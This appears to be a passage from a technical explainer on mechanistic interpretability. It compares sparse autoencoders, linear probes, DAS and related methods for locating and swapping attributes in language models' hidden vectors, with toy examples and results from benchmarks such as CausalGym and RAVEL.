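Suppose an SAE for the toy network has the dictionary vectors (1, 1) for the continent and (1, −1) for the language, and the L1 penalty makes every activation 0.2 too small. Paris has *c* = 2 and *l* = 1, so its latents are 1.8 and 0.8, which decode to (2.6, 1.0) instead of (3, 1). The error is (0.4, 0). Tokyo has *c* = 6, so its continent latent is 5.8. Replacing Paris's continent latent with Tokyo's and decoding gives (6.6, 5.0). The correction adds back the error of (0.4, 0), which gives the correct vector, (7, 5).

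The correction works perfectly here because the SAE makes the same error on both cities. Suppose instead that the encoder misses more of Tokyo's continent and gives its latent a value of only 5.0. With the error added back, the swap gives (6.2, 4.2), which means *c* = 5.2 and *l* = 1. The language is still correct, but the continent has moved only part of the way from 2 to 6. The rest of Tokyo's continent is in Tokyo's error, which the swap does not transfer. If we drop the error instead, the result is (5.8, 4.2), or *c* = 5.0 and *l* = 0.8, and the language is slightly wrong too.

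Adding the error back preserves whatever the dictionary fails to capture. This includes information about attributes that should stay the same, but also any information about the base city's continent, which can stop the answer from changing. Dropping the error removes that continent information, along with everything else the dictionary missed. If an SAE's latents never activate, adding the error back makes every swap do nothing, which still scores about 50% on Mueller and colleagues' balanced city prompts. Dropping the error would give every city the same vector, erasing whatever the model had stored there.

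Whether it is fairer to add the reconstruction error back or drop it depends on the question. Adding it back makes sense when testing whether particular latents encode the continent, since otherwise a failure may have nothing to do with those latents. Dropping it tests how well the whole dictionary describes the hidden vector. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger reconstruction error makes the SAE less faithful to the model.

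The reconstruction error is often large enough to matter. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden vectors at one layer with reconstructions from their SAE of 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs hurt prediction more in the residual stream than in the output of a single attention or MLP layer. They suggest that even small errors in the residual stream do harm because all later layers read from it. Both benchmarks test SAEs in the residual stream. However, these measurements come from replacing the vectors throughout a text. A swap at the city's name affects only one position, so it probably does less damage.

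*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on the faithfulness gap of Gemma Scope SAEs and reports that the gap widens with depth in Gemma 2 2B. The bounds are fairly loose, which the paper attributes to the jump in the JumpReLU activation function.

A sparse autoencoder can have a small reconstruction error without having useful latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent per vector. Each latent would then represent a complete hidden vector, so researchers could not use it to change a city's continent without also changing its language.

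### Matching coordinates to a variable

Huang and colleagues choose components or latents for the continent by converting the cities' hidden vectors to the new coordinates and training a linear classifier to predict the continent from them. An L1 penalty sets many of the classifier's weights to zero, and the coordinates whose weights exceed a small threshold become the feature. Changing the strength of the penalty changes how many coordinates the feature includes.

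The classifier never runs the rest of the language model, so it may select coordinates that the model doesn't use. It may also select a latent for the Japanese language, since a city where people speak Japanese is almost certainly in Asia. Swapping that latent would change the language as well. If two latents both activate on Asian cities, the penalty favors using only one, although the swap may need both.

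For PCA, Huang and colleagues found that the classifier mostly selected the first components, no matter how many it kept. For most attributes, the largest set of components gave the best result. This suggests that the classifier did little to separate the attributes. The penalty may be partly responsible, since a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to affect the prediction.

Mueller and colleagues choose components and latents with a DBM mask. Unlike the classifier, the mask is also trained on prompts whose answer should stay the same, so it learns to leave out a latent that changes the language.

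Sparsity makes the mask harder to learn in one respect. If a latent is zero on both prompts, swapping it changes nothing and its gate receives no gradient. For example, a pair of prompts that mentions no Japanese city can't train the gate of a latent that activates only on Japanese cities. With 50 active latents per prompt, a pair gives a gradient to at most 100 gates, out of 32,768 in the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries. By contrast, most neurons' activations differ at least slightly between any two prompts.

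Cunningham and colleagues also select by causal effect, but without a mask. They rank coordinates by how far swapping each one moves the model's predictions towards those for the counterfactual prompt, then swap the highest-ranked ones together. In their test, which changes a name in a sentence, shifting the predictions by a given amount required swapping fewer latents than principal components. However, they did not test whether other information stayed the same.

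Both benchmarks therefore use labels to select coordinates for methods that they describe as unsupervised, but only the mask selects them by their causal effect. With the classifier, Huang and colleagues use interventions only to compare penalty strengths and layers. The dictionary itself is still unsupervised, and researchers can train it once and reuse it for any number of variables, as long as they have labels for each.

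## Probes and the difference between readable and used information

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from a model's hidden vectors. Huang and colleagues used probes to choose among principal components and SAE latents, but a probe can also supply a feature by itself. Training a probe takes much less compute than training DAS, but the training doesn't depend on whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

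### From a classifier to a direction

For a variable with two values, a linear probe computes a score $w^{\top}h + b$ and predicts one value if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The score changes only when $h$ moves along the weight vector $w$. Scaling $w$ to length 1 gives a single direction that replaces $Q$ in the DAS formula. If the variable has more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per value, and the columns of $Q$ must span all of them.

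Two simpler methods need no gradient descent. Difference in means averages the hidden vectors for each value, say European and Asian cities, and takes the direction from one average to the other. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how much the vectors vary within each group. With averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and within-group covariance Σ, the directions before scaling are

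$$a_{\text{mean}} = \mu_1 - \mu_2, \qquad a_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes LDA favour directions along which cities in the same group barely differ.

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) looks for the subspace whose removal makes the variable unreadable. It trains a classifier θ together with a matrix *W*, whose rows are *k* perpendicular unit directions:

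$$\min_{\theta} \max_{W} \sum_{h} \text{CE}\left(\theta^{\top}(I - W^{\top}W)h,\; y\right).$$

Here *y* is the label and CE is the cross-entropy. The factor $I - W^{\top}W$ removes the subspace from the hidden vector. Updates to θ improve the predictions from what remains, while updates to *W* make them worse. Huang and colleagues then swap the removed subspace as they would a DAS subspace. On their benchmark, RLAP scored slightly above SAEs and below DAS.

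### A copy that the model never reads

Suppose that a hidden vector has two coordinates and that a city's continent is coded as −1 for Europe and 1 for Asia. Coordinate 1 holds exactly this value, but no later layer reads it. Coordinate 2 holds the value plus noise, and the noise is equally likely to be −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 or 1.2. The model answers "Asia" if coordinate 2 is positive and "Europe" otherwise, so it is right for 75% of cities.

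A linear probe can read the continent from coordinate 1 with perfect accuracy, whereas coordinate 2 alone allows 87.5% even with the best cutoff. The linear classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin uses coordinate 1 alone. Now let Paris be (−1, −1.4) and Tokyo (1, 1.4), and swap each of three directions:

| Direction | Accuracy of reading the continent from it | Paris after the swap | Model's answer |
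|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 (the probe) | 100% | (1, −1.4) | Europe |
| Coordinate 2 | 87.5% | (−1, 1.4) | Asia |
| (0.71, 0.71), both coordinates equally | 100% | (1.4, 1.0) | Asia |

Swapping coordinate 1 changes nothing for any pair of cities. Swapping along either of the other two directions works for every pair of a European and an Asian city that the model gets right. DAS would learn a direction close to coordinate 2, because only movement in that coordinate lowers its loss.

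Difference in means finds the third direction, since the two groups' averages are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). RLAP with *k* = 1 finds it too, because removing that direction leaves only noise, while removing coordinate 1 would still let a classifier predict the continent fairly well from coordinate 2. LDA makes the same mistake as the probe and picks coordinate 1, because cities on the same continent do not differ at all in that coordinate.

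Label-based methods can therefore fail completely or succeed, depending on how they treat redundant copies. Difference in means and RLAP succeed here because they include every copy of the continent, whether or not the model uses it. For the same reason, they may also include another attribute that differs between the two groups of cities, such as language.

### What a high probe accuracy can mean

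Well before anyone compared probes with DAS, researchers worried that a powerful classifier might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden vectors encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on the language model ELMo. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech in the real task. In the control task, they predicted a random tag that was assigned to each word in the vocabulary and stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these tags have no connection with grammar, a probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

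A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave a slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but a lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

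*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a model's representations cannot help with random labels. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the representations, and finds that this measure needs less probe tuning.

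Recent papers still use control tasks, which have to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

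A probe can pass a control task even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) reach at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes stay at the 50% baseline. A probe on coordinate 1 in the toy example would also pass such a test.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that real networks also encode information their task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

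Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input. When the networks started from random embeddings, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and close to each other. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues made the answer depend only on the first letters of two strings and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden vectors encoded it less well, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information partly because their hidden vectors have room for it.

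### Removing information and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a property from BERT's hidden vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove from every hidden vector the directions that the classifier uses.
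3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

The repetition deals with redundant copies, such as those in the toy example. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
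|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information does not harm word prediction. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to make this more than weak evidence, but the phrase-start result is enough to show that a readable property can be unimportant to the output.

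The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones was almost as destructive. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels after removal and fine-tuned its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to at least 92% for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

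How much a property matters also depends on BERT's task. For the results in the table, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

A linear probe trained to detect one concept may also use other features, even under ideal conditions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructs a setup as favourable as possible to learning only the target concept, and the trained probe still gives some weight to other features.

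### CausalGym

The toy example shows that a probe's direction can be useless, but in a real network it may well affect the output. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested this in *CausalGym* by swapping the values along directions that seven methods found. Their benchmark has 29 English grammar tasks, each made of pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". They used nine models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order.

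Each method learned one direction per layer and position from 400 examples. For PCA, this was the first principal component. K-means sorted the hidden vectors into two clusters without using labels and took the direction between the clusters' averages.

CausalGym measures how far a swap moves the model from the base answer $y_b$ to the counterfactual answer $y_c$. If *p* is the model's probability before the swap and $\tilde{p}$ the probability after it, the log odds-ratio is

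$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_c)} \cdot \frac{\tilde{p}(y_c)}{\tilde{p}(y_b)}\right).$$

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1. A log odds-ratio of log 8, or about 2.1, would make them equally likely, and any higher value would make "are" more likely. A value of 0 means the swap had no effect. Arora and colleagues take the score at the best position in each layer and average these scores over layers, so a method scores well if it finds an effective direction in every layer.

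To check whether a method can produce an effect regardless of what the model represents, they replaced the answers with arbitrary words. In a task about gender, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". Selectivity here is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus that on the arbitrary one, again at the best position in each layer. The table gives averages over all 29 tasks for three of the nine models:

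| Method | 14M: effect | 14M: selectivity | 410M: effect | 410M: selectivity | 6.9B: effect | 6.9B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| K-means | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 2.12 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 0.48 | 0.54 | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
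| LDA | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Probe directions affect the output. In the largest model, swapping one typically multiplies the odds of the counterfactual answer by about 30, while swapping a random direction has almost no effect. LDA directions have only slightly more effect than random ones, although LDA uses the same labels as the probe. A plausible reason is that LDA tends to pick directions with little variation, so swapping them hardly changes the hidden vector.

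DAS has by far the largest effect at every model size. After the correction, it leads only in the three smallest models, and in two of those by a small margin. From 160 million parameters upwards the probe is more selective, and from 1.4 billion upwards so is difference in means. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from having access to the model's outputs during training. (DAS even produces an effect in a Pythia model that has had no training.)

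Results from swapping the whole hidden vector support this conclusion. For the 14M model, a full swap has an average effect of 1.40, less than half that of DAS, although it transfers everything the model has computed at that position. One task is to choose between "ever" and "never" depending on whether the sentence began with "No" or "The", and the smallest model is right only 38% of the time. A full swap and the probe both have an effect of 0.10 there, while DAS reaches 5.50. DAS must be pushing this model towards the answer in some way that the counterfactual prompt does not.

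The toy example shows how this could happen. Rotating the DAS direction 18 degrees from coordinate 2 towards coordinate 1 makes the swap move Paris's coordinate 2 to 1.7, beyond Tokyo's own value of 1.4. The rotated direction strengthens the swap by using the clean copy, which the model never reads.

The correction may penalize DAS too much. A probe's direction depends only on how the labels divide the prompts, so it stays the same when "he" and "she" become "dog" and "give". DAS trains again on the new words, so its score on the arbitrary task measures how flexible the method is and doesn't prove that its direction for the original task is wrong. But the raw scores exaggerate DAS's advantage if the aim is only to change the answer, because a larger log odds-ratio adds nothing to IIA once a swap has made "are" more likely than "is".

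A probe's effect also depends on how researchers train it. In the 70M model, a penalty on large weights raised the effect from 1.72 to 2.70. Arora and colleagues do not determine why. A stronger penalty may turn the probe towards the difference in means, which in the toy example would add coordinate 2 to the probe's direction.

Each of these tasks involves a two-valued variable and a single direction. A probe that distinguishes singular from plural well may do worse on a variable such as country, which has many values and is closely tied to other attributes.

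### Predicting errors on unfamiliar prompts

A feature that the model uses should also be more informative about its answers when the prompts change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They fitted their predictors on ordinary prompts, then altered the prompts in ways that should not affect how to solve the task. They used five tasks:

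- IOI: find the name that appears only once in a short passage.
- PriceTag: decide whether a price falls within a range.
- RAVEL: name the country of a city.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions.
- UnlearnHP: follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

The simplest predictor is the probability the model gives to its own output. The others use hidden vectors. Huang, Tao and colleagues trained the same kind of linear probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using three sets of features: the last token of the prompt, the subspaces that DAS found for the task's causal variables, and "background" features outside those subspaces.

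They also introduced counterfactual simulation, which needs no examples of wrong answers. For a question about a city's country, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the test prompt and record its answer and the value of the country feature.
2. Copy this value into several other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Measure how strongly these runs now favour the test prompt's answer.

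If they favour it, the answer probably came from the country variable, as it does when the model solves the task properly.

On ordinary prompts, the probe on the last token did almost as well as the probe on causal features. Averaged over the five tasks, the AUROC was 0.90 with causal features, 0.88 with the last token and 0.73 with background features, where 0.5 is chance. On altered prompts, causal features had a clearer lead over the last token. Over ten kinds of alteration, the averages were 0.78 for causal features, 0.71 for the last token and 0.68 for background features. The table gives six of the ten:

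| Task and alteration | Output probability | Probe, last token | Probe, background | Probe, causal features | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.556 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, prompt in another language | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different example cities | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
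| MMLU, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor for eight of the ten alterations, and it predicted equally well when a task became harder. The model answered 89% of questions correctly when the example cities in the RAVEL prompt came from Vietnam, and 72% when they came from Suriname. The AUROC of the output probability fell from 0.90 with the Vietnamese cities to 0.69 with the Surinamese ones, while the AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

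The three probes give the fairest comparison of features because only their inputs differ. The advantage of causal features over the last token comes entirely from IOI, PriceTag and RAVEL. For MMLU and UnlearnHP, DAS located the variable at the last token, and the causal-feature and last-token probes perform almost identically. Counterfactual simulation takes more work than probing because it requires a causal model of the task and several extra runs for every prediction.

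A feature with high IIA can still be a poor predictor of errors. Huang, Tao and colleagues found that some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest the model computes the variables these features represent easily, whether or not its final answer is right. They would prefer the feature that better predicts the model's mistakes when two candidates have similar IIA.

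## Changing one attribute without changing the others

A swap can do well on CausalGym even if it replaces everything else the model has stored at that position. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) is stricter because it also tests whether the swap leaves the other attributes unchanged. Huang and colleagues used it to compare seven methods and a full-vector baseline on the same prompts.

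### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers five types of entity, each with its own attributes. The last two columns of the table describe the version for Llama2-7B.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities collected | Entities kept | Accuracy of Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 800 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 600 | 94.3% |
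| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 600 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | Biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 400 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 400 | 96.4% |

The attributes of a city are related in different ways. Its country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone makes its country easy to guess but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but the answers for both are numbers.

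Every base prompt is a query for an attribute. Some are ordinary sentences, and others are records in a structured text format with the "continent" field left open. Counterfactual prompts can also be queries for an attribute, or they can just mention an entity, like "Tokyo is a large city". Huang and colleagues took prompts of this second kind from Wikipedia.

They then kept the entities and prompt templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* takes the expected answers from the model instead of a list of facts, so its method can also train on prompts that the model answers wrongly.

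The Entity setting divides the entities, with half for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, and uses the same templates throughout. The Context setting divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities throughout. At layer 7, linear probes predict the country of unseen cities with 78% accuracy and their latitude with only 18%, but both figures are 100% for known cities in unseen templates. A method can therefore do well in the Context setting by recognizing individual cities, which doesn't help with the unseen cities in the Entity setting.

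### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Let $A(e)$ be the value of attribute $A$ for entity $e$, such as Europe for the continent of Paris. Let $b_A$ be a base prompt that asks for attribute $A$ of entity $e_b$, and let $c$ be a counterfactual prompt that mentions entity $e_c$. If Π is the feature that a method has found for $A$, and $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}$ is the model's output after the swap, the Cause score is

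$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b_A) = A(e_c)\right]\right].$$

The Iso score applies the same swap to prompts about the other attributes, and counts how often the answer remains that of the base entity:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b_{A^*}) = A^*(e_b)\right]\right].$$

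The Disentangle score is their average:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\right].$$

The score for an entity type is the average over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

Since Iso is an average, it can be high even when the method hasn't separated one pair of attributes at all. Suppose swapping the country feature always changes both the country and the language, but never affects the other four attributes. Cause is then 100%, Iso is 80%, and Disentangle is 90%.

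### Two ways to score 50 without finding anything

An intervention that does nothing scores about 50, as it does on the balanced city prompts of Mueller and colleagues. Its Cause score is close to 0 and its Iso score is as high as the model's accuracy, about 95% on these prompts, so its Disentangle score is between 48 and 50, or a little higher if the two entities sometimes share a value.

A perfect swap of everything the model has stored about the entity also scores about 50%, because Cause is 100% and Iso is close to 0%. More generally, suppose an intervention treats all attributes alike, producing the counterfactual entity's value in a share *p* of cases and the base entity's value in a share *q*. Then Cause is *p*, Iso is *q*, and their average can't exceed 50% unless the two entities share values.

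The paper's results for single attributes include examples close to both extremes. These are for unseen entities:

| Method and attribute | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM, birth year of a laureate | 0.3 | 98.6 | 49.5 |
| DBM, size of an object | 2.0 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| SAE, definition of a verb | 3.5 | 93.4 | 48.5 |
| PCA, past tense of a verb | 95.3 | 4.6 | 50.0 |
| PCA, third-person singular of a verb | 93.3 | 4.2 | 48.8 |

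None of these features isolates its attribute. The first three have almost no effect, and the last two carry nearly everything about the verb.

### The results for Llama2-7B

Here are the overall Disentangle scores:

| Method | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Full-vector baseline | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
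| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE beats the full-vector baseline by 8 points in the Entity setting, but it does no better than leaving the model unchanged. RLAP also does no better than that on unseen entities, and PCA does worse. DAS and MDAS score clearly above 50 in both settings, while DBM and MDBM exceed 50 by less than 4 points at best. Each figure comes from a single run, so small gaps, such as the one between the SAE and RLAP on unseen entities, mean little.

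The baseline falls well short of 50 because its swap often produces an answer that fits neither entity. By the argument above, *p* + *q* is 81%, so this happens in at least 19% of cases. One likely reason is that Llama2-7B splits "Paris" into two tokens. The swap replaces only the second token's vector, which leaves later layers with parts of two different names.

The scores also depend on the choice of layer. Huang and colleagues describe them as the best over all layers, but their appendix gives layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. The baseline's score can't be the best over all layers, because a swap at the city's name in the last layer comes too late to affect the answer and would score close to 50.

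The individual scores for unseen cities show what the methods actually do. Each cell gives Cause, then Iso:

| Attribute | PCA | SAE | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 45.2 / 32.7 | 15.2 / 82.5 | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Country | 58.6 / 36.3 | 70.0 / 40.4 | 83.8 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 |
| Language | 33.3 / 34.2 | 5.0 / 91.8 | 74.0 / 36.3 | 51.7 / 86.4 |
| Latitude | 44.2 / 32.7 | 17.4 / 92.1 | 63.2 / 52.7 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
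| Longitude | 35.4 / 39.3 | 21.2 / 93.3 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 46.0 / 93.1 |
| Time zone | 36.6 / 36.0 | 13.6 / 91.1 | 74.0 / 71.0 | 62.4 / 92.9 |
| Average Disentangle | 38.7 | 52.8 | 62.1 | 73.4 |

The SAE's features have little effect on the attribute they are meant to change, except for country. DAS changes the target attribute most often, but it usually changes other attributes too. MDAS is trained with a loss that penalizes these side effects. On average, its Cause score is 16 points lower than that of DAS, and its Iso score is 38 points higher.

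Cities account for most of MDAS's lead over DAS on unseen entities. The two methods perform about equally on physical objects, and MDAS is slightly worse on verbs. Neither finds a useful feature for the past tense. DAS scores 92.0 on Cause and 11.9 on Iso, so its feature replaces nearly the whole verb. MDAS, which adds a loss to DAS, scores 1.2 on Cause and 88.4 on Iso, so its feature does almost nothing.

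The SAE's features for a verb's definition and pronunciation have almost no effect, while those for the past tense and third-person singular replace most of the verb. Averaging hides this difference, so the SAE's scores for verbs, 44.0 on Cause and 52.1 on Iso, look like a moderate success on both.

The two settings can give very different results for laureates. No method scores above 2.3 on Cause for the birth year of unseen people. When the people appear in its training data, MDAS's Cause score rises from 2.0 to 12.3 for the birth year, from 4.0 to 27.4 for the award year, and from 28.0 to 72.8 for the country of birth. Much of what MDAS learns about laureates is therefore specific to those people.

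Later SAE results on RAVEL are higher. *SAEBench* (2025) selects latents with a mask learned from interventions rather than with a classifier, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B (0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Iso). These results use a different language model, dictionary and way of selecting latents from the 2024 comparison, and any of these differences could explain the improvement.

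### Feature size and depth

Huang and colleagues varied feature size from about 1% to about 50% of the coordinates. Larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores, so adding coordinates improves Disentangle only if they raise Cause more than they lower Iso. MDAS reached high scores with only about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes, DAS and MDAS did best with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions.

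Attributes also become easier to separate in later layers. In the first few layers, the country feature that MDAS finds doesn't work on unseen cities. From layer 8 its Cause score is fairly high, but Iso is only about 0.5. By layer 16 Iso has risen to 0.8, and Disentangle is at its highest. A plausible explanation is that the earlier vector mostly encodes the city's identity, which later layers use to look up the attributes one by one. If so, a swap at layer 8 would have to change the city's identity, which would change its other attributes too.

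If the same holds for other entities, layer 7 may be too early to separate the attributes of verbs and laureates, which may explain some of the low scores above.

### Completeness and selectivity

Averaging Cause and Iso is generous to methods that do little. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use a harmonic mean instead. They study interventions that a probe guides, and score two properties. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. (This is a different meaning of selectivity from that in control tasks and CausalGym.) Their overall score, reliability, is

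$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S},$$

where *C* is completeness and *S* is selectivity. An intervention that does nothing has *C* close to 0 and *S* equal to 1, so *R* is close to 0, while the ordinary average would be about 0.5.

On RAVEL, the same formula moves the SAE from well above PCA to well below it. When we take the harmonic mean of Cause and Iso for each attribute of unseen cities and then average the results, MDAS scores 69, DAS 59, PCA 38 and the SAE 29. This is somewhat unfair to the SAE, because Huang and colleagues chose the size of its features to maximize the ordinary average. They might have chosen larger ones if they had been maximizing the harmonic mean.

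Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The target property is the number (singular or plural) of the subject, and the property to protect is the number of the nearby noun "keys". After each intervention, separate probes estimate what the hidden vector now encodes. If $\hat{P}$ is the distribution that a probe gives for the target and $P^*$ is the intended one, completeness is

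$$C = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(\hat{P}, P^*),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Selectivity compares the probe's distribution for the other noun before and after the intervention in a similar way, scaled so that the largest possible change scores 0.

In BERT's final layer, the best settings of four methods gave these scores:

| Method | What it does to the hidden vector | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
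|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves it to the other side of linear classifiers' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nudges it until a non-linear probe changes its prediction | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the directions that linear classifiers use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases a subspace found by adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

RLACE finds the subspace that RLAP uses. INLP is the iterative nullspace projection from *Amnesic Probing*, and AlterRep uses the same classifiers. INLP removes the subject's grammatical number, while AlterRep replaces it with the opposite. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing does badly because every subject has a number, so the resulting vector corresponds to no possible input. Interchange interventions avoid this problem.

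No method was reliable in every layer. The non-linear methods were best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, which suggests that a linear subspace might miss some variables in earlier layers, but this result covers only one small model and one grammatical task. The scores also come from probes, so they measure what can be read from the vector, whereas RAVEL measures the model's answers. In the final layer, interventions that scored as more reliable generally did more to change BERT's choice of verb. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

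### Is the model entangled, or did the method fail?

Among city attributes, country and language are particularly hard to separate, as are latitude and longitude. When DAS learns a feature for one attribute in either pair, swapping that feature also tends to change the other attribute, and even MDAS doesn't prevent this. Language and continent, however, can be separated.

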